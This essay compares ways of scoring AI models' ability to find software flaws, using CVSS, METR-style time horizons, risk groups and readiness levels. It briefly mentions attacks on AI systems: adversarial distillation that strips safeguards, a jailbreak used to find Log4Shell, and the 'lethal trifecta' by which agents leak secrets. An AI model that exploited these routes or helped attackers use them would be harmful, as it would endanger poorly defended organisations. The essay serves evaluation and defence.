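Rankings are less stable when models have nearly equal scores. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models using only the questions that showed little bias towards any one model family. At most 4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed, but among pairs that started within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% reversed on four of the benchmarks.

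The choice of tests needs checking as well as the weights. *BenchScope* (2026) found that removing one largely redundant benchmark from a set of six dropped the leading model to fourth place, and that the choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than their weights did. If a list of dangers is badly chosen, trying a hundred sets of weights on it would give false reassurance.

For the two models in the example, the evaluator can vary how much more serious each level is than the one below:

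| Each level is this many times as serious as the one below | Model X | Model Y | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 1.6 | 1.0 | X |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | X |
| 2 | 7.0 | 8.2 | Y |
| 3 | 23.4 | 36.0 | Y |
| 10 | 2,059 | 4,033 | Y |

The order changes at about 1.67. If the steps can differ in size, another quick check is to add up the success rates from the most dangerous level downwards. X's running totals are 0.2, 0.7 and 1.6, and Y's are 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. A model whose running total is never lower than the other's, and is higher at least once, can't come out as less dangerous under any weights that keep the levels in order. Neither model passes this check, so the answer depends on the weights. If Y had also succeeded on 90% of the phishing tasks, its totals would be 0.4, 0.7 and 1.6, and it would come out as at least as dangerous as X under any such weights.

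## One AI capability scored under each scheme

Software companies and attackers both want AI models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. An evaluator could try to grade this ability using the logic of each older scheme. Those schemes weren't designed to grade AI capabilities, so the scores below are only meant as illustrations rather than ratings to reuse.

The Frontier Model Forum told Congress in June 2026 that an AI agent had found and fixed a flaw in the database SQLite in 2024. In spring 2025, researchers at Berkeley used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking ability. Models have improved since then. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, a substantial step above Claude Fable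 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

### CVSS logic: every capable model gets 9.8

CVSS scores a specific flaw in a specific product, but a model has no particular target. The scorer has to imagine a flaw that the model might find and, following FIRST's guidance, assume a reasonable worst case. For widely used software, that case is a flaw letting anyone on the internet take over a server, which scores 9.8.

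The Berkeley result makes such a find plausible even for GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 gets 9.8. Mythos 5.2 also gets 9.8, though it could presumably find many more flaws. CVSS doesn't measure how many flaws a model finds, how long it takes or how many of its reports are false.

Averaging the scores of the flaws each model finds would be worse. Suppose one model finds a single flaw that scores 9.8, and a better model finds the same flaw plus nine others that score 5.3 each. The averages are 9.8 and 5.75, so the better model looks less dangerous.

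Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, point out that no CVSS metric captures the danger from attackers who use AI, and propose a separate score for it. They divide an attack into four steps, from choosing victims to exploiting the flaw. For each step, an analyst asks how hard it would be to use AI:

- 0 if a ready-made AI tool exists
- 1 if the attacker would have to train a model but the data exist
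- 2 if software could generate the data
- 3 if it couldn't

A flaw's overall score is the lowest of its four scores. Mehra and colleagues tried this on a flaw in a service-desk program that scores 7.3 under CVSS 3.1. They got 0, which represents the least effort.

They assume an attacker with unlimited resources and knowledge, to avoid underestimating anyone. This has the same problem as the CVSS worst case. General-purpose models can now help with at least one step of almost any attack, so nearly every flaw would score 0. Taking the lowest score is also strange, because an attacker has to complete every step. A flaw with scores of 0, 0, 0 and 3 gets the same result as one with four zeros, even though the last step of the first attack is still hard.

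### Toxicity logic: the task length at which half the attempts fail

Toxicologists measure a poison's LD50, the dose that kills half of the rats. An evaluator can look for the difficulty at which a model fails half of the time, and could measure difficulty by cost, effort or the time a human expert would need. METR uses expert time and calls the result the 50% time horizon. The model corresponds to the rat, so a longer horizon means a more capable model, whereas a lower LD50 means a stronger poison.

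A model with a 2-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person who is new to the project 2 hours. The horizon refers to the person's working time, not the model's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR pays professionals to do the tasks and averages their successful times, using the geometric mean. Its suite has about 230 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results:

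*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Toxicologists fit the same kind of curve to doses.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By March 2026 the longest horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An LD50 is more precise, with a margin of a factor of about 1.7 either way.

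The interval is so wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.2, METR relied mainly on one demanding task and on information from Anthropic. The title of METR's latest update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

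Other errors come from the method. METR (2026) estimated how much various choices affect recent models in an analysis of its own assumptions:

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the fitted curve | Other reasonable curves give up to 35% less |
| Whether to count tasks that are publicly available | Leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but most models by no more than 10% |
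| Mistakes in the human times | Correcting them might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, or by anything from 0% to 60% |

Some corrections raise time horizons instead. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for those failures increases horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's score.

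A model's headline score, its 50% horizon, can fall when the model becomes more reliable on easy tasks. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper.

### The same midpoint, different dangers

Two poisons with the same LD50 can differ greatly at other doses, and models with the same horizon can differ in the same way. Suppose two models both have a horizon of 12 hours, one with a slope of 0.6 (roughly what METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply) and the other with a slope of 1.2. The formula gives these success rates:

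| Human time for the task | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 82% | 95% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 16% |
| 120 hours (three working weeks) | 20% | 6% |
| 1,200 hours (30 working weeks) | 6% | 0.4% |

The steeper model is the better assistant for everyday work. It succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3 hours 47 minutes, compared with 1 hour 11 minutes for the shallower model. But the shallower model is about 15 times as likely to succeed on the 1,200-hour task. If experts need that long to find the worst flaws in well-studied software, the shallower model is much more dangerous, and the 50% horizon doesn't show this.

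Nobody can yet measure this difference reliably. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the last three rows are extrapolations. METR also found that giving every model the same slope predicted new results better than fitting a slope for each one, which suggests that much of the apparent variation in slope between models is noise.

"Half of the time" is also ambiguous, which matters because an attacker can try again. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. But if the model always fails on a third of the tasks, retrying can't raise its success rate above two thirds.

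Hours, like milligrams, are on a ratio scale, so one horizon can be twice as long as another in human time. That doesn't mean twice the ability, and still less twice the danger, which makes horizons a weaker source of weights than they appear. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that human time converts unevenly into difficulty for an AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

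A horizon is specific to a set of tasks as well as to a model. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles, treats its horizons as summaries of one benchmark and warns against reading them as fixed properties of a model. METR's suite mixes software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon isn't specific to finding flaws.

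To use the toxicity approach, an evaluator would need a set of flaws and the time experts take to find each. No such time exists for a flaw that no human has found. METR has the same problem with tasks that none of its human testers can complete, so a researcher estimates their length instead. Such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length only about 80% of the time. The toxicity approach still separates models much better than CVSS does, but it is weakest for the flaws no human has found, which matter most.

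### Risk-group logic: the level depends on the defenders

For a model that finds software flaws, the number of people who can use it corresponds to a pathogen's spread, and patching corresponds to treatment.

A powerful model would fit group 3 if only trusted organisations could use it and companies patched quickly. It would fit group 4 if anyone could download it and the flaws it found stayed unpatched. As with tuberculosis, mixed cases fit neither description, so a committee would have to decide whether a freely available model is still group 3 when most companies patch within days.

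Limited access is hard to maintain. The Frontier Model Forum warns about adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's answers without permission. The new model picks up some of the stronger model's abilities but not its safeguards, and its makers may release it publicly.

Patching lowers the level, but only for organisations that install the fixes. Suppose a model can find 100 flaws in a popular program, and its developers use the model first and fix 80 of them. An attacker with the model can then use 20 flaws against a company that installs the fixes, but all 100 against a clinic that doesn't. The Forum expects the greatest impact on targets with weak defences and outdated systems, and singles out small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government. A bank and a rural water company could reasonably put the same model in different groups, just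 as two countries can for the same virus.

The comparison with medicine is limited because a measles vaccine protects people against future cases, while a patch removes one flaw and leaves the model able to find others. If a new model can find another 150 flaws in the same program, the level goes back up, so a committee would have to revisit its decision after every major release.

### Readiness logic: where did it work?

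The published results cover three test environments:

| Environment | Result | Rough readiness level |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Mythos Preview completed every CyBench task | 4 |
| Realistic test network | A version of GPT-5.5 solved a complex one built by the UK's AI Security Institute | 5 or 6 |
| Real software | GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 3.7 found 15 unknown flaws, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20 | 7 or above |

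Models found real flaws in 2025, about a year before any model finished the benchmark. This reverses the order in NASA's scale, which is based on the field being harder than the laboratory because space is expensive to reach and unforgiving. For finding flaws, the real environment is often source code that anyone can download, and an agent needs to succeed only occasionally to produce a list of 15 flaws. A test network is a better guide to whether an agent can break into an organisation, which requires getting through several stages in a row.

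Readiness levels therefore show that models can find flaws in real software, which is already known, but not how often they do. GPT-4.1 gets about the same level as its much stronger successors.

Elsewhere the gap between tests and real work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how AI performs in research inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because Naam estimated the benchmark figures from the models' scores on a general capability index. But even if the ratios are ten times too high, the tasks that models can handle in real research are only about a quarter to a third as long as the benchmarks suggest.

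This gap may affect finding flaws less than it affects research, because an expert can usually check whether a reported flaw is real. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that AI models performed much worse on "messier" tasks, which have less structure.

The scores also respond differently to events:

| Event | CVSS logic | Toxicity logic | Risk-group logic | Readiness logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
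| A better model comes out | Stays at 9.8 | Horizon gets longer | May rise | New model has to prove itself again |
| Defenders fix most of the flaws | Stays at 9.8 | No change | Falls | No change |
| Anyone can download the model | Stays at 9.8 | No change | Rises | No change |

An evaluator tracking what models can do would prefer the horizon, but a government deciding whether hospitals need urgent help would learn more from the risk group, because the other three scores don't account for patching or access.

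### The baseline moves

All four schemes also face problems that come from AI. One is that a model's uplift depends on what else is available, and the alternatives improve quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and two and a half months later Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If horizons double every seven months, comparing a new model with last year's best model instead of today's overstates the gain by a factor of about 3.3.

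Even specialists misjudge the speed of AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March that forecast seemed much too conservative.

CVSS had a milder version of this problem, since a flaw becomes more dangerous when someone publishes attack code. It has a separate group of metrics that can change over time, but these didn't help the many users who looked only at the base score. EPSS works better here because its scores update daily without any work from users.

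On Anthropic's jailbreak scale, the score for a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell can drop to zero. An evaluator could avoid that by publishing the absolute result next to the uplift. Some of the change is also predictable. According to the Frontier Model Forum, researchers forecast in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%.

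### Abilities combine

Finding a flaw does little harm by itself, but it becomes dangerous when the same system can also write an attack, choose victims and carry on without supervision. The Forum gives the "lethal trifecta" as a simple example from AI agent security. An agent is much more likely to leak secrets if it can read private data, take in content from untrusted sources and send messages to the outside. The Forum suggests that no single agent should have all three abilities in riskier uses.

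A weighted sum handles this badly, since it still counts two of the three towards an attack that needs all of them.

Chemists have the same problem when one ingredient strengthens another, so they use test results for the whole product when they have them. That is a better model than multiplying readiness levels. For an AI agent, it means testing the complete system, including its tools and permissions, and adding up separate scores only where nobody has run that test.

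### Attackers adapt

Attackers respond to safeguards and to cheaper tools, whereas a poison doesn't change when a regulator classifies it. According to the Forum, in autumn 2025 an attacker produced the first known malware that used general-purpose models to write malicious functions as needed. Less skilled criminals have also sold ransomware that AI wrote for them.

Cheaper attacks also change who is worth attacking. If a break-in takes $10,000 of skilled labour and a small clinic would pay a ransom of $3,000, a rational criminal would not attack it. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, that clinic and every similar one become profitable targets. A score based on past attacks would have put their risk near zero.

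A comparable problem arose with Sri Lanka's pesticide bans, because people who could no longer get paraquat might take something else. Dawson and colleagues therefore forecast a range that depended on the substitute. An evaluator could likewise make two estimates for a safeguard, one for attackers who give up and one for attackers who switch to the next-best model.

Software security is a closer precedent than pesticide regulation, because people who swallow pesticide aren't trying to defeat the regulator. EPSS learns from a large record of attacks, so it adjusts as attackers change, though always somewhat late.

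### Severe outcomes are too rare

Nobody has that kind of record for AI-assisted catastrophes, and a few years without one are weak evidence of how likely they are. If catastrophes happened at random at an average rate of one a year, there would still be a 5% chance of three years without any. At 95% confidence, three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above about one a year.

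Group 4 organisms, the most dangerous pathogens, pose the same problem because laboratory infections with them are very rare. Committees relied instead on evidence from natural outbreaks, such as the many deaths caused by Ebola virus, but AI has no comparable natural record.

Toxicologists tested on rats instead of people and corrected some of the resulting errors once hospitals had enough human cases. An AI evaluator would have to start with smaller harms, such as break-ins at single companies, and extrapolate from them to disasters. METR's experience suggests that this extrapolation would be very uncertain. It has about 230 tasks with known results, and its estimates still become unreliable as a model approaches the end of the scale.
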